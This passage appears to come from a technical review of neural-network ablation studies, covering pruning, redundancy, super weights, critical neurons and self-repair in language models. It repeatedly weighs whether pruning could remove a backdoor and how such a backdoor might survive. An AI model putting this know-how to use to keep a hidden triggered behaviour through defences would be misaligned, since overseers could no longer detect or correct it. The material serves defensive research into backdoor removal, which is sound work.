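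| Lowest-ranked neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 79.3% | 45.1% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 22.4% | 43.3% | 6.7% |

Removing the first 10% of neurons lowered both maths models' scores by only about 2 points, but lowered the small coding model's by almost 18. The larger models lost less throughout. Deleting the same number of neurons at random did more damage in all four models, so the ranking identified neurons that mattered less for the task. After the heaviest pruning, fine-tuning raised the larger maths model's score from 57.9% to 73.8%. Siam and colleagues also found that this model had trouble stopping. With 30% of its neurons removed, it still solved 69% of the problems, but almost all of its outputs ran on into repetition or failed to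 end.

### Wider networks have more to spare

The larger Qwen models' tolerance fits a pattern that Casper and colleagues measured more systematically in image classifiers. They trained networks at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their normal width, ablated random units, and recorded the share of test images whose predicted label stayed the same. This is a stricter test than accuracy, because a network can change many of its answers and still get the same number right.

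From these curves, they estimated how many units each network could lose at random before 20% of its labels changed. They also counted the redundant units. With two exceptions, both counts more than doubled on average each time the width doubled. The number of units that were neither prunable nor redundant also grew, but more slowly, so not all of the extra width was spare.

The type of spare unit depended on how the network's starting weights were chosen. Two common methods, Glorot and He, draw random weights that tend to differ in size. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets that differed only in width and in which of these methods they used. With one method, wider networks became much more resistant to random ablation, while the correlations between their units rose only slightly. With the other, resistance improved much less, but the units became far more correlated. Accuracy held up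 with width in both cases, so two networks can be equally accurate and equally wide but differ in how well they withstand ablation.

Casper and colleagues also trained networks on images with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. These networks also developed spare units as they got wider, so spare units aren't a sign that a network has learned anything general.

### Diffused redundancy

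Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, studied how many neurons from one layer are enough for a new task. They took image networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the neurons in the penultimate layer, and trained a linear probe on them without changing the network. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class. On CIFAR-10, a probe on a random 20% of the neurons in a ResNet50's penultimate layer (about 410 of 2,048) came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on the full layer.

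They call this diffused redundancy and measure it as

DR = 1 − f / n

where n is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest subset size that is good enough. A size is good enough if random subsets of that size reach, on average, at least a fraction δ of the full layer's performance:

average of T(subset) / T(full layer) ≥ δ

T is the accuracy of a probe trained on those neurons. A DR of 0.9 means that 90% of the neurons can go. There are far too many subsets to test them all, so Nanda and colleagues tried a few sizes and drew five random subsets of each. With δ = 0.9, they got these values:

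| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

How many neurons a layer can spare depends heavily on the task. The same ResNet50 layer can lose 90% of its neurons for CIFAR-10 but only 20% for Flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes may need more neurons, and Flowers has 102 classes while CIFAR-10 has 10.

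A wide layer can also lose a larger percentage of its neurons, partly because it starts with more. For CIFAR-10, the table implies that about 100 to 200 neurons were enough in all six networks, although the layers range from 384 to 4,096 neurons. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower penultimate layers, redundancy shrank, and a version with only eight neurons in that layer needed nearly all of them.

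Many random subsets of a layer's neurons work because a large enough sample captures most of the variation in the layer's activity that any set of its size could. Nanda and colleagues compared random subsets with principal components, the combinations of neurons that capture the most variation. Once a subset contained more than about 20% of the layer, it worked nearly as well as the same number of top components. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and other training methods meant to stop neurons from depending on one another had almost no effect on the amount of redundancy.

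As Nanda and colleagues dropped neurons, most of the lost accuracy came from a few classes. A subset of neurons can therefore do well on average while losing most of what it needs for one class. A backdoor is also a narrow behaviour that average accuracy doesn't measure.

### From random subsets to top-ranked neurons

The finding that a random fifth of a layer is enough doesn't show that deleting the top 5% would do little harm, because a random fifth nearly always contains some of that top 5%. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the top 5% is about 102 neurons, and a random sample of 410 would include about 20 of them on average. The chance that it would miss all 102 is less than one in a billion. Experiments with random subsets therefore almost never test what happens when all the top-ranked neurons are gone.

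A new probe can also compensate for damage that the original network, with its fixed output weights, cannot. In the stop-sign example with two identical neurons and output weights of 10 and −5, deleting the first neuron disabled the backdoor. A probe trained on the second neuron alone could give it a weight of 5 and recover the original 10 points. The second neuron still carries all the information after the deletion, but the network's own output weight of −5 turns it into the wrong answer.

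Retraining does the same on a larger scale, since it lets every remaining weight adapt. It can restore a behaviour that pruning removed if the training data contain examples of it. This probably helps a defender, because fine-tuning on clean images can rebuild the ordinary task but gives the network no triggered examples to relearn the backdoor from. The fact that pruned networks easily recover their ordinary accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor would survive.

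Siam and colleagues tested the inference more directly by reversing their ranking and deleting the neurons most selective for the task. The models came close to failing after losing about 5% of their neurons and collapsed at about 10%, often producing nonsense. Removing the same share from the bottom of the ranking had lowered the maths models' scores by about 2 points. The networks had many spare neurons, but these couldn't make up for the loss of the most task-specific ones.

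The damage was also fairly specific, since the models' outputs on unrelated questions and conversation stayed relatively close to those of the originals. However, Siam and colleagues measured this by similarity of meaning, which is a more forgiving test than solving a maths problem. Maths and programming also need many correct steps in a row, so a modest loss at each step could ruin the final answer. A backdoor that only has to flip one label might survive much heavier damage.

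## What happens when important parts of ordinary networks are deleted

Several groups have deleted parts of ordinary trained networks and measured the damage without retraining the networks. Large image classifiers mostly lost accuracy gradually, while some language models stopped producing usable text after losing three neurons or even one weight. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose what to delete, since in much of the image work they deleted parts at random.

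### Paths through a residual network

A residual network, such as ResNet-18, consists of blocks of layers. Each block adds its result to its own input, much as a transformer layer adds its result to the residual stream. If block i receives yᵢ₋₁ and computes fᵢ, its output is

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) describes a residual network as a collection of paths. At each block i, a path either goes through the residual function fᵢ or skips it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting block i makes its output yᵢ equal to its input yᵢ₋₁, which removes the half of the paths that went through fᵢ. VGG has no skip connections, so all its data must pass through every layer.

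Deleting a single block from a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, made no noticeable difference in most cases. The exceptions were the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, and deleting one of those had only a modest effect. By contrast, a 15-layer VGG network fell to chance accuracy when it lost any one of its layers.

Veit and colleagues then deleted several blocks at random, and the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. Each deletion halves the number of paths, so deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ paths, about a thousandth of the original number (the paper gives a millionth, which seems to be a slip). The network still classified about four in five images correctly, compared with one in ten for guessing.

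The number of paths greatly overstates the redundancy, because all the paths share the same 54 blocks. A network that relied entirely on one block would have just as many paths, but it would fail without that block. Most of the paths also seem to matter little in training. More than 95% of them go through 19 to 35 blocks, but Veit and colleagues found that paths longer than about 20 blocks carried almost no gradient. The finding that no single block was essential is better evidence of redundancy. But Veit and colleagues didn't rank the blocks and delete the ten most important together, which could have done much more damage than deleting ten at random.

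### Deleting neurons in random order

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, deleted neurons by setting them to zero one after another, without restoring any, and plotted accuracy against the number deleted. They averaged the curves over ten random orders. For convolutional networks, they deleted whole channels from the last three layers.

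Morcos and colleagues used these curves to compare networks that had learned general rules with networks that had memorised their training data. To force memorisation, they shuffled some or all of the training labels. Every network started with nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, but the memorising networks lost accuracy after markedly fewer deletions. They suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to hit something the network needs.

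The pattern also held for networks trained without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and training images, the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. Across 192 other networks with varied training settings, the area under the deletion curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

Training with dropout protected the memorising networks only until the share of neurons deleted reached about the share that dropout had switched off in training. Beyond that, their accuracy fell quickly. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand dropout by storing just enough copies of what it has memorised. It is unclear whether a backdoor would be as fragile, since an ordinary backdoor follows one simple rule and doesn't require the network to memorise thousands of unrelated labels.

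Morcos and colleagues also tested whether a neuron that responds mainly to one class is especially important. They measured this with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then ablated neurons one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less.

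This result concerns damage to the task as a whole, so a neuron could be vital for one class in ten and still have a small effect on the average. By contrast, Siam and colleagues' models collapsed on the task that the deleted neurons were selective for. Selectivity is therefore probably a better guide to what a neuron does for its preferred task than to its overall importance. A neuron's strong response to a backdoor's trigger is a reason to test that neuron, but it doesn't prove that the backdoor depends on it.

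### Testing every neuron in a small network

Averaging over random deletion orders can hide a few neurons that matter a lot. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) ablated single neurons in a network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Its first hidden layer had only 20 neurons, and their importance varied widely.

| Neuron deleted | Overall accuracy lost | Effect on particular digits |
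|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lost more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 points | 5 improved by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 points | Mostly affected some 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | 11.6 points | Mostly affected 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | Little effect |

One neuron is 5% of this layer, so deleting the top-ranked 5% meant deleting a single neuron, which removed almost half of the network's accuracy. Deleting one neuron at random would pick that neuron only one time in twenty. Three other neurons were about as dispensable as neuron 6.

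Meyes and colleagues also deleted neurons in pairs, which did more damage than the two separate deletions added together. They interpret this as redundancy. Neurons that partly back each other up would produce this result, because each can compensate for some of the other's loss unless both are deleted.

In VGG-19, a much larger network, they deleted 1% to 25% of a layer's filters at a time, choosing groups with similar weights rather than choosing at random or by importance. This could be a harsh test if similar filters do similar jobs, because it removes a filter together with its likely substitutes. Deleting larger groups generally did more damage, but the effect varied greatly between layers, and also between classes. As in the small network, some classes improved.

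In a separate experiment on recovery, Meyes and colleagues repeatedly deleted random filters from one of the two most important layers of VGG-19 and retrained the network after each round. The network regained most of its lost accuracy within one pass through the training data, even with up to 80% of the layer's filters gone. That pass covered 1.2 million labelled images, far more than the 500 that Wu and Wang allowed a defender.

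### Three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model

The strongest evidence against redundancy comes from language models. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would disable the model. The sets they found contained between 3 and 45 neurons.

Their method begins with a short text, 30 tokens long in the main experiments. They add random noise to the numbers that represent the text and record how much each neuron's activation changes. After K = 100 repetitions, neuron s gets the score

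importance(s) = (1/K) Σ |activation without noise − activation with noise|

They then delete neurons cumulatively from the top of this ranking until perplexity rises at least tenfold. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Model | Neurons deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
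| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The rise in perplexity of up to 20 orders of magnitude occurred in Gemma-7B, although the paper's abstract mentions it together with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Qwen's perplexity rose about 2,000-fold, which was still enough to stop it from producing readable answers. It therefore scored zero on all seven benchmarks, including multiple-choice questions on which guessing would earn some points. The damaged Llama model answered a question about the capital of France with a row of backslashes.

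The share of the network these neurons make up is less clear. Qin and colleagues report over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model but don't explain how they counted them. Their percentages imply about 226 million neurons in Llama-3-8B. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, count only 1,245,184 in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size. Their count is easier to interpret because they define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix. A handful of neurons is a tiny fraction by either count, so the difference doesn't affect the main result.

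Most of the critical neurons were in the down-projection, the weights that combine the outputs of a layer's neurons into the numbers added to the residual stream. A "neuron" there seems to be one of those numbers. Each number combines the outputs of thousands of ordinary neurons, so deleting it removes more than deleting one ordinary neuron would.

For two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues deleted every possible combination of the four critical neurons. These are the resulting perplexities:

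| Critical neurons deleted | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1.59 million | 387,000 |

Any one of the four neurons was enough to keep the model working fairly well, so they seem to have been backups for one another. Qin and colleagues instead describe them as a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends on the others, but in that case the first deletion should have caused the collapse. The model had few backups, and all of them were at the top of the ranking.

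An ablation ranking would probably have missed these neurons, because deleting any one of them had almost no effect. Rankings by activation size and gradient size also failed to identify a critical set. When Qin and colleagues deleted up to 1,000 neurons in either order from three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, perplexity rose only modestly.

### Neurons that every task uses

Ji and colleagues had more success with activation size because they looked for neurons that were active on several tasks. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, maths, programming and other languages. Within each weight matrix, they selected the neurons whose average activations were among the largest on all four prompts, ranked them, and deleted increasing numbers from the top. They use the term "keystone neurons" for those whose deletion disables the model.

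Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 90 keystone neurons, or 0.0072% of its neurons. Deleting them reduced its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 71.3% to zero, and its maths, programming and multilingual scores also fell to zero. Deleting 90 random neurons left the MMLU score at 70.6%. The model failed just as completely when Ji and colleagues replaced the keystone activations with their average values instead of zero, so unnatural zeros alone don't explain the collapse.

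A model can score zero on every benchmark and still partly work. Qwen3-8B also scored zero on all four tests without its keystone neurons, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. It could still predict existing text fairly well and seems mainly to have lost the ability to write an answer.

The keystone sets changed little when Ji and colleagues used different prompts for the same four kinds of task. The overlap between sets, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one set, averaged between 74% and 97% depending on the model. The search discarded any neuron that was highly active on only one task, which partly explains why the keystone neurons affect everything.

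### Super weights

Deleting a single weight can severely damage some language models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, call such a weight a super weight. Llama-7B has one, in the down-projection of an early layer. Setting it to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. Setting the 7,000 largest other weights to zero, including some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy only to 69.2%.

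A super weight matters because it multiplies an unusually large activation. Each number that the down-projection writes to the stream is a sum over the layer's neurons:

Yⱼ = Σ Xₖ Wⱼₖ, summed over the neurons k

Xₖ is the activation of neuron k, and Wⱼₖ is the weight that connects it to number j in the stream. If one Xₖ and its Wⱼₖ are both far larger than usual, their product makes up nearly all of Yⱼ. Yu and colleagues call the resulting enormous number in the stream a super activation. Because later layers add to the stream without replacing it, this number persists at the same size through the rest of the model. It appears in the same place whatever the prompt.

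To find a super weight, they run one prompt through the model and look for a layer where the input and output of the down-projection both spike. The position of the input spike gives k, and that of the output spike gives j. They set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the large spikes are gone. Most of the models they examined had at most three super weights, and none had more than six.

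Without its super weight, Llama-7B puts too much probability on common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues restored the super activation but left the super weight at zero, the model recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

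Super weights may have caused some of the collapses that Qin and colleagues observed. A super weight contributes to one of the numbers that the down-projection outputs, so deleting that number also removes the super weight's effect. Both studies found the damage concentrated in the same component, but the super weights were mostly in early layers, and Qin and colleagues found critical neurons in both the first and last layers.

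### A replication with mixed results

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion test on ten models. In five, they set the weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had identified to zero, and all five models collapsed. In OLMo-1B, for example, setting two weights to zero raised perplexity from 13.1 to 47,951. In the other five, they set the two largest weights to zero, and this had no measurable effect.

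Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse doesn't occur in all language models. But they chose the weights in the second group by size alone, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that removing a very large weight can be harmless. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that searching for activation spikes may find critical weights that a ranking by size misses. The test shows that size is a poor way to find super weights, but not whether those five models have any.

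Other results suggest that most of the five models do have a few critical parts. Qin and colleagues or Ji and colleagues disabled four of them (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct), or their instruction-tuned versions, by deleting between 4 and 90 neurons in each. A test that deletes only two weights may also miss critical parts that have backups. In the small Llama models, deleting any two of the four critical neurons raised perplexity by less than 2, so deleting even the right two weights might have seemed nearly harmless.

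### Shared machinery and separate skills

The parts whose removal causes a total collapse seem to do something the model needs for almost every input. Super activations appear whatever the prompt, and keystone neurons are highly active on four very different kinds of task. Qin and colleagues found the same three critical neurons in one model using texts in five languages. Removing these parts disrupts everything that later layers compute, so the many other neurons that support maths or translation can't compensate.

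A network can usually use many features to recognise a single class or perform a single skill. A classifier might recognise a stop sign by its colour, outline or lettering, and if it loses some of the neurons that detect one of these, it can still use the others. This is probably one reason large image classifiers lose accuracy gradually under random deletion. Maths and programming skills did collapse when Siam and colleagues deleted the most selective neurons, but this took about 5–10% of the neurons instead of three neurons.

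Network size complicates this distinction. Recognising a 1 is a narrow skill, but in the digit classifier with 20 neurons in its first layer, it depended heavily on one neuron. A wider network has room for more supporting features, but it may still rely on a few shared parts, as the 72-billion-parameter model does.

The collapse of a whole language model after a few neurons are deleted is poor evidence that a few neurons carry a backdoor, because a backdoor is a narrow behaviour. Deleting a model's critical neurons would probably stop a backdoor, but it would also stop everything else the model does. A defender could delete these neurons by accident. Qin and colleagues found their critical neurons by ranking changes in activation, and a defender who ranks neurons by how much the trigger changes their activation uses a similar score. Neurons with very large activations can rank high on such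 a score because even a small relative change in them is large in absolute terms. Before deleting the top-ranked neurons, the defender would need to check that the model doesn't also depend on them for ordinary inputs, and to test them both individually and together.

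## Language models that compensate for deleted components

When an attention head is deleted from a language model, later heads and neurons often change their output in ways that partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It differs from ordinary spare capacity because the compensating parts may do little for the behaviour, or even work against it, before the deletion, so an importance ranking computed on the intact model can miss them.

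### Mary, John and the name-mover heads

The best-studied example is the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. One prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Researchers measure success by the margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

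Earlier researchers had traced much of the answer to three heads, called name-movers, which attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. They had also found eight backup name-movers that contribute more when the main three are missing. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group's own output adds to the margin, excluding any effect through later components.

| | Intact model | Main three deleted |
|---|---|---|
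| Three main name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name-movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Deleting heads that had contributed 2.52 points to the margin lowered it by only 0.28. The backups tripled their contribution, which offset 1.11 points of the loss, about half of the recovery. The other 133 heads offset slightly more, 1.17 points, because their combined effect changed from opposing "Mary" to slightly favouring it. The heads' contributions don't add up exactly to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute.

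Gong and colleagues also compared deleting heads one at a time with deleting them together. These are the resulting falls in the margin:

| Heads deleted | Separate effects added up | Deleted together |
|---|---|---|
| Three main name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Deleting both groups together reduced the margin by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. Deleting the backups reduced it by 0.30 points when the main name-movers were intact, but by 1.02 points when they had already been deleted. This resembles the max(a, b) example, except that the backup is partial and deleting either group alone has some effect. These heads also don't account for all of the behaviour, since the model kept about half of its margin and still got 71% of the prompts right with all eleven deleted.

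In another test, Gong and colleagues deleted the three main components and held the backups at their original outputs so they couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57 points, so the backups' response causes part of the recovery.

The backups seem to take over gradually rather than switch on at some threshold. When Gong and colleagues turned the main heads down by 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the average damage from deleting one backup rose in almost equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

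### The Hydra effect and later evidence

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late layers of neurons, which normally lowered the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected of teaching models to keep backups.

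Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers of all these models. It was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens, and for some tokens it exceeded the head's direct contribution.

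Rushing and Nanda identified two causes of self-repair. The first is that a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this division amplifies everything that remains. By a rough estimate, the amplification made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. The second cause was a small number of neurons that had been cancelling part of the head's output and did so less when the head was removed. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten most important compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

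### Conditional co-ablation

A researcher who already knows some of the main components can look for their backups by measuring every other component twice, with the main ones present and with them deleted. Gong and colleagues call this conditional co-ablation. For a candidate u and a set S of main components, the score is

score(u) = E(change from deleting u when S is gone) − E(change from deleting u when S is present)

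E measures the size of a change in the model's output:

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², summed over all tokens i

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. The measure subtracts v̄ because adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Researchers can compute it without knowing the right answer.

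A head that matters equally with and without S scores zero, however important it is. A backup scores high because deleting it matters more after S is gone.

Scores computed for each component separately in the intact network can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a disconnected neuron, as the earlier proof showed with the counterexample q + (1 − q)·b. Conditional co-ablation distinguishes them because only the backup has an ablation effect once the primary component is removed. Real backups are easier to find because they contribute a little even in the intact model.

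Gong and colleagues tested how well several rankings separated the eight known backups from the other 133 heads. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
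| Effect of ablation after deleting the main three | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from taking the difference between the two conditions, because a ranking computed only after the deletion still mixes backups with heads that were important all along. The choice of deleted heads also matters. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose deletion changed the output by about as much as deleting the name-movers. When they deleted these sets instead of the name-movers, the average AUC was only about 0.40.

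Despite an AUC of 0.941, the ranking has errors near the top, where a defender would delete heads. Only four of the eight known backups ranked in the top eight, and six in the top twenty. Holding the top eight heads at their original outputs lowered the model's performance by 0.90 points, compared with 0.57 for the known backups, so some of the other high-ranking heads may be backups that earlier researchers missed.

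Gong and colleagues also ranked heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the main name-movers. This ranking identified backups with an AUC of 0.93, but its top eight heads included only three known backups. Deleting all eight reproduced the effect of deleting the known backups less well than deleting conditional co-ablation's top eight did. The proof therefore rules out judging components one by one, but a score that compares them with the main components can work on an intact model.

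Conditional co-ablation also depends on what the researcher puts in S. With only one of the three name-movers in S, the AUC was 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74. A defender who has found part of a backdoor might therefore be able to find more of it, but including irrelevant neurons in S would make this harder.

The evidence outside this one task is weaker. In twelve tests on four types of head, the score had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models on repeating a random sequence of tokens. They deleted four main heads along with ten more that the method selected, and in every model this did more damage than deleting ten random heads. But in four of the eight models, at least one ranking from the intact model picked ten heads whose deletion did even more damage.

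### The counterweight account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, some components always oppose the main ones, and deleting the main ones releases this opposition without activating anything new.

Four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The margin here is the average logit of the tokens for the correct verdict minus the average logit of the tokens for the wrong verdict.

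Only one neuron in the Llama model, and two in each of the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, carried much of the behaviour. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the margin. This swap also adds a signal for the wrong answer, so removing the neurons' signal without reversing it would probably reduce the margin by about half as much.

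Ahmad and colleagues then varied the core's signal gradually. If m is the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and d is the distance from m to its normal activation, they set

activation = m + λd

The dose, λ, sets the neuron's activation. At λ = 1, the activation is normal. At λ = 0, it no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and at λ = −1, it has the value from the partner statement.

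At each dose, they measured the contribution of other neurons and of similar small parts of the model, which they call directions. A direction's contribution is how much the margin falls when its activation is replaced by the value from the partner statement. For direction r, they found roughly a straight line:

contribution of r = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

The constant ownᵣ is what r contributes when the core gives no signal, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γᵣ is how strongly r responds to the core. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. One with a negative slope is a counterweight. For one Gemma neuron on true statements, the constant was −0.33 and the slope −0.73, which gives these values:

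| Dose λ | Core's signal | Neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −1.06 |
| 0 | None | −0.33 |
| −1 | Reversed | +0.40 |

A researcher who only removes the core's signal sees the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and may conclude that the neuron is compensating for the loss. On the counterweight account, the neuron follows the same rule throughout, and it subtracts less because the signal it responds to is gone.

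Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold for the whole model, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output raises or lowers the logits of words related to truth and falsehood.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses (λ) of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The typical error was about 9% of the direction's range. However, a curve through the same three points predicted the new values considerably better. Almost any smooth response also looks fairly straight over a short range, and this one levelled off beyond λ = −1. The tests are therefore good evidence that compensation is gradual, as it was in Gong and colleagues' experiment with the name-movers. They are weaker evidence that it is exactly linear, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge.

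They also computed, from the weights alone, how closely the core's output matches what each direction reads from the residual stream. This match had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of the slope in the four models. Finding counterweights without running the model would be useful, but this measure correlated about as strongly with each direction's effect in the intact model, so it may partly measure general importance.

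The dose may also partly explain why self-repair looks so noisy. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2 and d is 1, so setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2, which goes well past "no signal" and pushes the model towards "false". If the activations were 1 and −1, zero would be the midpoint and the dose would be 0. So two researchers who each zero a neuron, or one who zeroes the same neuron on two prompts, may be making quite different changes.

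### Where the accounts agree and differ

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. They treated two of the three main name-movers as the core and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven had a measurable and roughly linear response, and all seven were counterweights. L10.h7 (head 7 in layer 10) had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127. Earlier researchers had found that L10.h7 suppresses whichever name the model is about to predict. Of the seven heads that Ahmad and colleagues class as backups, five fitted the law, with slopes between −0.018 and −0.127, and the other two had no measurable slope.

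Although the two accounts use different terms, in both of them compensation grows gradually as the main components weaken, and an ablation test on the intact model underestimates the components involved. The linear law can also describe a backup. A head with a constant of 0.21 and a slope of −0.14 contributes 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 when the core is inactive. Gong and colleagues measured these direct contributions for L10.h6, which they present as a typical dormant backup.

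However, L10.h6 is also one of the two backups for which Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable slope. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Gong and colleagues deleted all three name-movers and measured the head's direct contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in only two of them and measured the head's total effect on the margin. Nobody has run both measurements under the same conditions, so it isn't clear whether L10.h6 fits the law.

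The two kinds of compensation differ more when the compensating component is deleted too. Deleting it does further damage if it has started to support the behaviour, but does no damage and may even help if it has only stopped opposing the behaviour. GPT-2 small's eight backups clearly give support, since deleting them after the main three caused a further loss of 1.02 points. L10.h7 works against the answer in the intact model, so deleting it there should make the model more confident in "Mary".

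Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the two effects separately on the same task. They use the identity

remaining damage = lost contribution − released suppression − backup response − normalisation

Released suppression is the change in heads like L10.h7. The backup response is the net change in all the other heads and layers of neurons, and normalisation is the effect of rescaling the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, Gupta and colleagues deleted the ten heads that contributed most to the answer. The model recovered 0.97 points of the lost margin, of which 0.51 came from the backup response, 0.32 from released suppression and about 0.14 from normalisation. Suppression in the intact model totalled only 0.41 points, so little was left to release. When they deleted twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least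 twice as large as released suppression.

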